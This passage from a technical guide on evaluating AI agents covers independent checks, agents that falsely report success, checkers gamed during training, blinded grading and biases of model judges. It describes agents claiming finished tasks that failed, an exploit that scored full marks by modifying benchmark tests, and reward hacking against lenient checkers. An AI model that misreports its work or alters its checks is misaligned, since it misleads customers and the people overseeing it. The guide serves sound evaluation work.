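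The agent must also be unable to alter the check or its data. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. It worked because the benchmarks ran their tests in an environment the agent could modify. The airline's checker should run outside the agent's environment and use records the agent has no permission to change, such as the payment company's log.

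### Three kinds of independence

A check that reads the right database can still fail if it depends on the agent's report of what it did, the training reward or the injected fault.

A check is independent of the agent's account if the agent's claim of success can't turn a failed run into a pass. MedAgentBench, a benchmark with simulated medical records, doesn't meet this condition. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that whenever an agent tries to change a record, the benchmark returns a message that the change succeeded but never makes the change. The grader then uses that message as evidence, so its score can show that the agent sent the right request, but not that any record changed. The benchmark's developers had documented this simplification in their paper, but the agent can't know about it.

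Zhang and colleagues show the same problem with a banking task in which the agent has to verify a customer's identity. They took a successful run and removed the tool call that recorded the verification. The customer still gave her date of birth in the conversation, so a checker that accepted the conversation as proof passed the run. A checker that required the database record rejected it. Zhang and colleagues' rule is that a checker must not use the transcript to overrule the database on a question the database can settle.

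A final test that is independent of the training reward doesn't use the checker that scored the training runs. Training reinforces whatever that checker accepts, including any errors it misses, and the checker would miss the same errors again in the final test.

A check is independent of the injected fault if it gets its facts by a route the fault didn't affect. Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor that compared an agent's final answer with the tool outputs in code. Over all fault types, it lowered the share of runs with a wrong or unsupported claim from 17.3% to 13.4%. But it didn't help when a tool returned only part of the data: the share was 38.3% without the monitor and 40.7% with it. The agents' totals matched the rows they received, but some rows were missing. The researchers could still count these failures because they graded the answers against the true values.

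### Testing the checker

The team can test its checker on runs for which it already knows the right verdict:

- The reference solution should pass, and so should a different correct solution.
- A run that does nothing should fail if the task requires a change. So should one that only produces the right words.
- A near-miss should fail, such as a run with one step missing or one value wrong.
- Scoring the same run twice should give the same verdict and leave the database unchanged.

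To see whether tests like these would find scoring defects, Chen planted seven classes of defect in the scoring code for three sets of tasks. Two of the sets, τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, share a scorer, and Chen wrote the third set for the study. The tests caught 54 of the 57 cases in which the defect demonstrably changed the scorer's behaviour. On all three sets, they missed the same defect, which hid the scorer's own errors.

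Zhang and colleagues tested the official checkers of six benchmarks by running solutions that they knew to be right or wrong.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Defects found |
|---|---:|---|
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 146 | 33 accepted a near-miss; on 24 others, doing nothing passed the database comparison |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 gave full marks to a fix with a section missing |
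| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 got different verdicts on identical input; 47 rejected a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 accepted a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 accepted a defective output |

These are minimum counts, since other wrong solutions might also pass. On the 33 τ²-bench tasks, the checker caught only 53% of the near-misses on average. The other 24 tasks all come from the airline domain, and their reference solutions make no change to the database. On 23 of them, the checker requires nothing in the agent's messages either, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. If training made an agent give up more often, its score on these tasks wouldn't fall.

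Checkers can be too lenient or too strict, like the SWE-bench tests that rejected correct fixes. In Agents' Last Exam, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the code and were left with 158 suspected defects, of which 91 made a checker too lenient and 29 too strict. One checker compared only five totals, so it gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer".

A faulty tool can also cause errors that look like the agent's. In AgentDojo, another agent benchmark, the car-rental tool's success message includes the end time, but the tool never stores it. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that at least 5 of the benchmark's 25 tools that change data don't work as described. The airline's team should therefore run each tool by itself and check what it writes.

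### How often agents report false success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 runs on τ²-bench by models from eight families. Advani searched the final message of each of the 1,730 runs that the benchmark marked as failures for phrases that claimed success or admitted failure. Human labels agreed with this method in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline domain and 47% in retail, although the paper's introduction gives a range of 44% to 52%. They were about 10% of all runs in each domain. Their share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Language models that read the transcripts were poor at telling false successes from real ones.

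In the telecom domain, only 3% of failures (15 runs) were false successes. The customer, played by a language model, can check the state independently and may immediately correct an agent that wrongly announces a repair, which could explain the low figure. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain in the study where the customer can check, and its tasks and tools also differ from those of the other domains. The search phrases may also contribute, since some concern refunds, which would rarely come up in phone repairs. To test the explanation, researchers would have to run the same telecom tasks with and without the customer's ability to check.

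Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. This figure covers only the two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure. Advani left out two designs that always recorded success, as well as 3,120 runs that recorded nothing. The agents also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure isn't a good estimate for current agents.

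*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that 78% of a GPT-4o-mini agent's failures on τ²-bench airline tasks left the database wrong without any tool error, so checking for error messages would have missed them. This category is broader than silent failure because it includes these cases regardless of what the agent told the customer.

When a tool fails, how often an agent states a wrong or unsupported answer as fact depends heavily on what the tool returns. Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents in 2,100 runs with tool faults, and each agent gave such an answer in between 6% and 26% of its runs. The rate was 38.3% when a tool returned partial data and 15.3% when it denied permission. To find out whether the content caused the difference, they kept the fault at the same point in the task and changed only the response. Misleading partial data led to false answers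 in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% for an explicit refusal.

An agent's success rate can stay almost the same while false answers become more common. When the researchers in the same study stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, the share of correct runs hardly changed, from 45.6% to 45.5%, but the share with a false answer rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

### Measuring before claiming success

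Computer-aided design (CAD) is well suited to studying silent failures because software can measure a finished part exactly. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, asked four models to write code for 13 mechanical parts, such as a plate with four holes. Each model attempted each part three times under each of three conditions, for 156 runs per condition. They counted a run as a silent failure when the agent declared the part finished and the part was valid but missed at least one requirement.

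| Condition | Correct parts | Silent failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| One attempt, no feedback | 64.1% | 22 of 156 |
| Measurements required before a claim | 77.6% | 5 of 156 |
| Planner, coder and checker | 61.5% | 4 of 156 |

In the second condition, the harness built each version of the part and returned its measurements without indicating whether they met the specification. It accepted "done" only after the agent had seen the measurements of the final version. In the third condition, one model played all three roles, and the checker used the same measurements to decide whether the part was finished.

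The planner, coder and checker system had far fewer silent failures than the single attempt but no more correct parts. In 53 of its 60 failed runs, it never produced a valid part, and it also withheld 11 correct ones. It mostly replaced silent failures with visible ones, which an engineer might well prefer, but it didn't reduce error.

To separate the effect of the feedback from that of the rule about claims, the researchers repeated the second condition without the rule. The agents got the same feedback but could declare a new version finished before seeing its measurements. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, and the share of correct claims fell from 96.0% to 67.6%. This is strong evidence that the rule makes claims more accurate. The evidence that it reduces silent failures is weaker, because the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056) and one of the four models had fewer silent failures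 without the rule. For two of the models, the repeat runs also took place three months later.

The researchers found that their checker had been too lenient, so they made it stricter and regraded 519 runs. Eighteen changed from pass to fail and none changed the other way. This revealed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set, including a plate whose holes went only 5 mm into 8 mm of material. A co-author who was a mechanical engineer then graded a sample without seeing the checker's verdicts. Excluding one ambiguously worded task, the checker had counted 18 parts as silent failures, and the engineer accepted 3 of them. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the difference between the conditions is much larger than these errors. With that task excluded, the conditions had 16, 2 and 0 silent failures out of 144.

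### How a checker used in training can hide a shift

Suppose the airline's team tests its agents with the same checker it used as the training reward. The checker catches 90% of the untrained agent's silent failures but only 45% of the trained agent's, because training reinforced the kinds of failure the checker misses. It counts the failures it misses as successes.

| | Before training | After training |
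|---|---:|---:|
| Correct runs | 240 | 280 |
| Silent failures | 28 | 60 |
| Silent failures the checker finds | 25 | 27 |
| Silent failures it counts as correct | 3 | 33 |
| Measured successes | 243 | 313 |

The measured number of silent failures barely changes, from 25 to 27, although the actual number more than doubles. The measured gain in success is 17.5 points instead of the actual 10.

The 90% and 45% are invented, but a checker can become less reliable as a model trains against it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those of three stronger models. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to mark as met, the share that all three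 stronger models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

This share could also rise because the model had fewer real improvements left to make, so it doesn't directly measure how many errors the checker missed. But the medical model's score on a separate benchmark peaked partway through training and then fell, which suggests its answers were getting worse. When a stronger model did the checking, the share of wrong credit did not trend upward, though it stayed between 15% and 28%.

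In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the most harmful errors are those a model can learn to trigger. In one experiment, a model trained with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. In another, programming tests accepted some bad solutions, but the share of these errors didn't grow over 800 training steps. They found no training studies of checkers for long agent tasks, so we don't know how large the effect usually is for agents like the airline's.

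### Auditing apparent successes

To find out what its checker misses, the team can take a random sample of apparently successful runs from each arm and compare them with the full booking and payment records. The sample has to be random because checking only suspicious runs would find more failures but wouldn't show how common they are. Testing the checker on planted failures can't replace this comparison, since the trained agent may fail in ways nobody thought to plant.

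Suppose the team audits 100 apparent successes from each agent and finds 1 silent failure before training and 11 after. If $N$ runs passed the checker and $m$ of the $a$ audited runs were silent failures, the estimated number it missed is

$$M=N\,\frac{m}{a}$$

That gives about 2 missed failures before training (243 × 0.01) and 34 after (313 × 0.11). Adding the failures the checker found gives about 27 and 61 silent failures, close to the true 28 and 60. The estimated gain in success falls from 17.5 points to about 9.5. The checker's estimated miss rate (missed failures divided by all silent failures) is 9% before training and 56% after.

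These estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of about 1 to 13 missed failures before training and 18 to 59 after. The intervals don't overlap, so the audit is large enough to show that the trained agent has more missed failures. There are only 556 apparent successes in total, so the team could also audit them all.

Checkers can raise false alarms too, so the team should also audit some of the runs that the checker marked as silent failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula that corrects for both kinds of error:

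$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the estimated rate of silent failure, $p$ is the share of runs the checker marks as silent failures, $q_1$ is the share of real silent failures it catches, and $q_0$ is the share of other runs it correctly leaves unmarked. Suppose 15% of the trained agent's runs are silent failures, and the checker catches 45% of them and wrongly marks 2% of the other runs. It will then mark 8.45% of all runs, which the formula corrects to (0.0845 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.45 − 1) = 15%.

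The team has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ separately for each agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one set of rates for several models assumes the checker is equally reliable on all of them. If the airline used the untrained agent's 90% catch rate for both agents and ignored false alarms, it would estimate silent failure rates of 7% and 7.5% and miss most of the increase. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a checker's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

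The formula is unreliable when the checker is very poor. When $q_0+q_1$ is close to 1, the checker is hardly better than chance, and small errors in the estimated rates produce large errors in the result. A checker that finds no silent failures may be missing them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that monitor transaction agents, concludes that without independent human checks, a reported failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate.

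Silent failures can remain even when an audit finds none. If a share $r$ of apparent successes are silent failures, the chance that $n$ random audits find none is $(1-r)^n$. This chance is 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$, so after $n$ audits without a silent failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$ (the rule of three). If 300 random audits from a large test find no silent failures, up to about 1% of the apparent successes could still be silent failures. Among 10,000 apparent successes, that would be up to about 100 customers with a false confirmation. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 audits without a silent failure.

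## Grading trajectories without knowing which agent produced them

An end-state check can show that the customer still has the Tuesday flight, but not why. The agent may have misread the fare rules, accepted a false "success" message or run out of steps while waiting for a tool. To find the cause, someone has to read the run. The reader can also grade how serious a failure was when the harm depends on what the agent told the customer. If the agent succeeded, the reader can judge whether it had good reasons for its actions or was lucky. Where an end-state check exists, its result overrides the reader's judgment of whether the agent succeeded.

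These grades call for judgement, so the grader's expectations can affect them. Suppose an agent repeats a timed-out change without looking up the booking. A grader may call this persistence if they know the agent had robustness training, but carelessness if they know it didn't. If enough doubtful cases are graded this way, the trained agent will seem to make fewer serious errors even if it doesn't.

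### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have measured this effect in drug and surgery trials where two assessors graded the same patients, one who knew which treatment each patient had received and one who did not (a blinded assessor). Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*. Most outcomes were subjective, such as whether a wound had healed.

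For each trial, they calculated the odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it. They then divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors'. A result below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. The average result was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96. If graders with this much bias had measured the airline's success rates, the 10-point gain would have looked like a gain of about 18 points.

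The unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than the blinded ones among treated patients, and 18% fewer in the control groups. Yet the two groups of assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and regrading a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the bias. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* lists a similar result for outcomes measured as the time until an event, with a ratio of 0.73.

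Other studies suggest a smaller effect or none. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared trials that had blinded assessors with trials on the same topic that didn't. For subjective outcomes, the average ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of blinding. The three that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials gave a combined ratio of 0.86, with an interval from 0.81 to 0.92. A bias of that size would make the airline's 10-point gain look like 13 points.

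The comparisons within trials deserve more weight, because separate trials can differ in many ways besides blinding. But trials that use both blinded and unblinded assessors may not be typical, so the average size of the bias is uncertain. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend blinding despite their result. Blinding is also easier for the airline than for a hospital, because it is easier to hide which agent produced a saved run than which treatment a patient received.

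### How to blind the graders

The team can prepare and grade the runs as follows:

1. Someone who won't grade gives each run a random code and keeps the key until all grades are final.
2. The same person removes model names, dates, file paths and checkpoint labels, which identify saved versions of a model. System prompts have to go too, because the arm with the better prompt would otherwise be obvious.
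3. A program converts all the runs to one format. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that can use tools, does this with runs from different models so that their output styles are less likely to bias the judge.
4. The program mixes the arms in random order and gives each grader the runs from every arm for a given task. Otherwise, a strict grader who happened to read mostly one arm would make that arm look worse.
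5. Two people grade each run independently, and a third, who is also blind to the arm, settles disagreements.
6. Each grader first decides whether the agent's process was sound, without seeing the end-state result. The grader then gets the result and, if the run failed, grades the cause and severity.

The last step is to judge the quality of each decision separately from its outcome. A grader who already knows that a run failed may find fault with decisions that were reasonable at the time. The team should also define the causes in advance and set the order in which graders apply the definitions, because that order affects how many runs are assigned to each cause.

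To find out whether the blinding worked, the team can ask graders to guess which arm each run came from. Clinical researchers summarise such guesses with the Bang index, calculated separately for each arm:

$$B=\frac{\text{correct guesses}-\text{wrong guesses}}{\text{runs graded in that arm}}$$

Random guessing would give an index of 0, and 1 means every guess was right. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?*, the assessors scored 0.09 for patients who had the real treatment and −0.10 for the control group, so they apparently couldn't tell who had been treated. One of the three assessors answered "I do not know" every time, which made that person's index impossible to calculate. The airline's team should therefore require a guess.

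Graders can also guess well without recognising either agent. If they expect training to help, they may guess "trained" for every success and "untrained" for every failure. If the trained agent succeeds in 70% of its runs and the untrained agent in 60%, these graders would guess correctly for 70% of the trained agent's runs and 40% of the untrained agent's, giving indexes of 0.4 and −0.2. The team should collect the guesses before revealing the end-state results, then compare guesses among runs with the same outcome. Asking graders what they based their guesses on also helps the team hide the arm better next time.

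### What style and length give away

Two agents can still look different after their labels are removed. The trained agent may look up the booking after every time-out, or start every message with the same phrase. A grader who has read 20 runs could recognise these habits and guess that the more careful agent is the trained one.

Run length can also influence grades. *AJ-Bench* notes that successful runs on its graphical-interface tasks typically had fewer steps than failed ones. It therefore includes some long successes and short failures, so that a judge can't do well by looking only at length. This makes sense for testing a judge, but the airline can't select its runs this way because that would change the failure rates it is trying to measure.

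Trying to remove all differences in style can destroy evidence. The trained agent's extra lookups may reveal which arm produced a trajectory, but the grader also has to assess them. If the team had a language model rewrite the final messages in a neutral style, the model could replace "the change should now be in place" with "the change may be in place", turning a silent failure into a visible one. It might also correct a wrong booking number without anyone noticing.

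The team should therefore leave the tool calls, their arguments and results, and the messages to the customer unchanged. It can safely remove decorative formatting. It can also have one grader read only the actions and tool results, and another read only the final message to decide what it claims. The actions may still reveal the arm, so the team still needs the guessing test. If the guesses are much better than chance even among runs with the same outcome, the team should report this and rely less on the subjective grades.

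### Biases of model judges

A language model can grade thousands of runs cheaply, and the team should hide which agent produced each run from it too. But model judges have biases that this doesn't remove.

When a judge compares two runs side by side, their order can affect its choice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models in about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers that people had compared, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured one position by 0.4 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19 points. If the trained agent's run always appeared in the position that Qwen favours, the trained agent would win about 69% of comparisons between equally good runs.

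Repeating the comparison in the same order wouldn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Yet swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 19% of the pairs in MT-Bench and 37% in JudgeBench, a harder set. The airline's team should either run each comparison in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as ties, or have the judge grade one run at a time.

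The evidence on whether an answer's length affects the judge's choice is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between extra length and the judge's choice, with values below 0.011 for all 21 models. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports a susceptibility to length of 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first comes from natural variation among ordinary answers and the second from answers researchers had altered.

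*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested for length bias by adding repeated sentences to good answers. The judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of English cases and 25% of Hindi ones. These rates are rough because the test used only ten original answers per language.

KC extends the method to agents. The tester takes a correct run, damages a copy in a known way and checks whether the judge prefers the original. The nine kinds of damage include changing an argument in a tool call, inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and repeating steps to make the run longer. KC suspects that a judge may prefer a smooth-sounding run even when its tool-call arguments are wrong, but *BabelJudge* gives no results for agent runs, so it doesn't show how often judges miss such errors.

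The airline can measure this on its own runs by changing booking 4471 to 4417 in one call and nothing else. The change has to make the run worse. One of KC's nine changes removes an intermediate step, which would do no harm if that step was a redundant lookup.

KC also lists, as a known bias, a judge's preference for outputs from its own model family. The airline's two agents share a base model, so this bias might affect both equally. But if a teacher model wrote the example runs for robustness training, the trained agent may have picked up the teacher's style, and a judge from the teacher's family could then favour that agent. The safest choice is a judge from neither the agents' family nor the teacher's.

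### How a false cue changes a verdict

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether a label or comment can sway judges that are able to run code, query databases and inspect files. They used four judge models on five sets of agent runs. Each judge graded each run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then graded the run three more times with an added note saying that a domain expert had reviewed it and reached the opposite verdict.

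The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of runs. In one example, an agent had moved 200 rows to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the run 0.99. When given a note that the run had failed, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the run. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the run overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

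Brown and colleagues had three models classify what went wrong, including Claude Opus 4.7, which was also one of the four judges. In between 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it to agree with the note. These judges were also more likely to defer to the note on runs they investigated for longer, so telling a judge to investigate more may not help.

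A note that asserted a particular error had more effect than one that asked the judge to check for it, and a claim from an expert had more effect than one from an earlier model judge. On four of the five sets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success.

Warning the judge that earlier reviews might be wrong reduced harmful changes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%, but the note also corrected fewer of the wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%. That second drop is weak evidence of how useful such notes are in practice, because the researchers always made the note contradict the judge, so it was right whenever the judge was wrong.

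Brown and colleagues didn't test whether naming the arm has the same effect, but a label such as "this run comes from the robustness-trained agent" also suggests an answer. The team should keep such labels out of the judge's prompt and file paths, and shouldn't show one grader's verdict to the next. An agent's own account of its work can also sway a judge, so the judge should grade the actions and the resulting records before reading that account.

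### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Teams often check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with a person, but two graders can agree often just because most runs belong in the same category. Suppose two graders independently mark 100 failed runs as serious or minor:

| | Grader B: serious | Grader B: minor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grader A: serious | 5 | 5 |
| Grader A: minor | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 runs. But each marks only 10% of runs as serious, so if they handed out those grades at random, they would still agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

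$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value here is low because the graders agree on only 5 of the 15 runs that at least one of them called a serious failure.

Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

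Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between their 85% agreement and their kappa of 0.48 to chance agreement, but that explains only part of it. With their estimate of about one third for chance agreement, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 would mean about 65% agreement. The rest of the gap probably arises because the 85% excludes pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. Two agreement figures are comparable only if they cover the same cases.

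A judge's agreement with people also varies with the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. The airline therefore has to test its judge on its own runs. Agreement also depends on which human judgments are used for comparison. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a judge that matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but matched the majority of experts in only 51%.

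Even a high kappa doesn't show that the grades are right, because graders can share the same mistake. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges and several people decided whether medical answers expressed enough uncertainty. On a sample of 50 answers, all four models were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, so adding more model judges might not have brought the result closer to that clinician's grades. Leaving out judges from the same company as the tested model seemed to work better than a majority vote, but the sample was too small to be sure.

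The two clinicians didn't agree very well either, with a kappa of 0.47. This is partly because most answers fell into one category, which lowers kappa even when graders make few mistakes. The airline should publish the full table of grades along with kappa, so that readers can see which categories the graders disagreed on.

### When a judge makes more mistakes about one arm

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that measuring how often a judge accepts bad runs or rejects good ones requires labels that can be treated as true. The team needs these labels for each arm, because if the judge's error rates differ between arms, the arms can appear to perform differently when they don't.

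Suppose 20% of each airline agent's runs have an unsound process. The judge catches 90% of these for the untrained agent but only 60% for the trained one, whose explanations seem more careful. It also wrongly marks 5% of each agent's sound runs as unsound.

| | Untrained agent | Trained agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs | 400 | 400 |
| Unsound runs | 80 (20%) | 80 (20%) |
| Unsound runs the judge catches | 72 | 48 |
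| Sound runs it wrongly marks | 16 | 16 |
| Total it marks as unsound | 88 (22%) | 64 (16%) |

The judge reports a 6-point improvement although nothing has changed. Hiding the arm's name wouldn't prevent this, because the agent's style causes the mistakes.

To correct the result, blinded human graders can label a random sample from each arm without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team then adds the difference between the human and model grades in the sample to the judge's overall rate:

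$$\hat\theta=J+(h-j)$$

Here $J$ is the share of all runs in the arm that the judge marks as unsound, and $h$ and $j$ are the shares of the sample that the people and the judge mark as unsound. Suppose that, in a sample of 100 runs from each arm, the judge marks 22 of the untrained agent's runs and 16 of the trained agent's, while the people mark 20 of each. If the judge marks the same shares of all runs, the corrected rates are 22 + (20 − 22) = 20% and 16 + (20 − 16) = 20%, so the false improvement disappears.

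A real sample would rarely match the true rates this closely. With 100 human labels per arm, the 95% interval for the corrected difference would be about 0 ± 9 points. With the human labels alone, it would be about ±11 points, so a judge that makes this many errors adds little precision. If people graded all 800 runs, the interval would narrow to about ±5.5 points.

The correction treats the human grades as true, so disagreements among the human graders should go to the adjudicator before the team calculates anything.

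### When an agent succeeds by a poor route

In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) measured how often programming agents pass their tests despite a disorderly process. They analysed 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their software labels each step of a run as exploring, writing code, testing or organising the work. It then compares the run with a map built from other successful runs of the same task and scores it out of 100. Successful runs that score below 47 count as "Lucky Passes".

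Of the 1,136 successful runs, 122 (10.7%) were Lucky Passes. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 77.3% of its runs, but 18.7% of those successes were Lucky Passes. Sahoo and colleagues divided the 122 runs into five groups:

| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs |
|---|---:|
| Repeated, poorly planned attempts until one worked | 42 |
| A partial fix that passed because the tests had gaps | 41 |
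| A short fix that the agent never tested | 19 |
| A valid but unusual solution | 15 |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

The 10.7% includes runs that reached the right result by an untidy route, which isn't necessarily an error, so it isn't an error rate. The researchers themselves labeled 15 of the runs as taking a valid alternative route. Only the 41 partial fixes, 3.6% of the successful runs, clearly suggest that the result itself was deficient. Better tests would catch those without anyone grading the process.

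The method also tends to penalise unusual routes, because it measures how closely a run resembles other successful runs. This would be a particular problem in a robustness test. If the map came from runs without faults, an agent that found a way around a broken flight search could score badly for doing what the training was meant to teach. Seven annotators agreed closely on the labels for individual steps (kappa = 0.933), but that doesn't show that the low-scoring runs were lucky.

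A stricter definition of an unsound process would be more useful for the airline. A grader could mark a run as unsound only after naming a step and a situation, consistent with what the agent knew at the time, in which that step would have caused a failure or harm. Repeating a timed-out payment without a key or a lookup meets this definition even if the first payment never went through, because the agent couldn't have known that. The team can confirm this by running the same task in the version where the first payment did go through. Three unnecessary flight searches don't meet the definition, and the extra compute they used is already in the compute log.

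## Comparing the whole distribution of errors

Once the team has graded all 800 runs, it can compare the two agents outcome by outcome. It should compare each outcome's rate (its share of all runs), because a failure type can make up a larger share of the failures even as it becomes rarer. Suppose another training method had produced the agent in the last column.

| | Untrained agent | Trained agent | Alternative agent |
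|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 240 | 280 | 280 |
| Visible failure | 120 | 40 | 84 |
| Silent failure | 28 | 60 | 24 |
| Needless stop | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Silent failures, share of all runs | 7% | 15% | 6% |
| Silent failures, share of failures | 17.5% | 50% | 20% |

Silent failures make up a larger share of failures for both newer agents than for the untrained one. But the alternative agent misleads fewer customers than the untrained agent, while the trained agent misleads more than twice as many. This share is useful for narrower purposes, such as estimating how many of the airline's failed bookings nobody has noticed yet.

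The share of failures due to one cause is easy to misread, as a robotics study shows. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added planning, memory and positioning aids to a household robot and raised its success from 19 to 47 of 100 matched attempts. They report that handling objects emerged as the dominant remaining cause of failure, but it was already the main cause in 43 of the original 81 failures. If that number had stayed at 43, its share would have risen from 53% of the original failures to 81% of the remaining 53, even though the robot had become no worse at handling objects.

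### The transition table

Rates can't show which runs changed. The trained agent could have reached the same totals without any visible failure turning silent. For example, training could have fixed 72 visible failures, turned another 8 into needless stops, and made 32 correct runs fail silently. The airline would then have a different problem to fix, because the new silent failures would come from tasks the agent used to do correctly.

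A transition table shows whether training removed errors or only moved them. Each row is an outcome before training, each column is an outcome after it, and each cell gives the number of pairs of runs with that combination. The two runs in a pair have the same task and fault schedule.

| Before training | Correct after | Visible after | Silent after | Needless stop after | Total before |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
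| Correct | 216 | 6 | 14 | 4 | 240 |
| Visible failure | 52 | 28 | 32 | 8 | 120 |
| Silent failure | 8 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 28 |
| Needless stop | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Total after | 280 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 400 |

The outcome stayed the same in the 262 pairs on the diagonal and changed in the other 138. The first column contains 64 recoveries, where the untrained agent failed and the trained one succeeded (52 + 8 + 4). The first row contains 24 disruptions, where the reverse happened (6 + 14 + 4). The trained agent therefore had a net gain of 40 correct runs. Of its 60 silent failures, 32 were in pairs where the untrained agent had failed visibly and 14 were in pairs where it had succeeded.

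Researchers who compare versions of a model call disruptions negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measures them as a share of all test cases, which gives 24/400 = 6% for the airline. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the old model got right, which gives 24/240 = 10%. Both papers call the result the negative flip rate, so the team should state which denominator it used.

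Some new errors may be avoidable. Yan and colleagues trained new image classifiers to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images it had classified correctly. The share of images that the old classifier got right and the new one got wrong (negative flips) fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the overall error rate hardly changed (30.3% and 30.5%).

The table also shows which runs the team should read. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) pairs a programming agent's runs from before and after reinforcement learning, but concentrates on tasks that only the trained agent solved. Those runs can explain the improvement but not what the training broke. The airline should read a random sample from every large off-diagonal cell, and every run in the small off-diagonal cells that involve silent failure.

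### How many of the changes are chance

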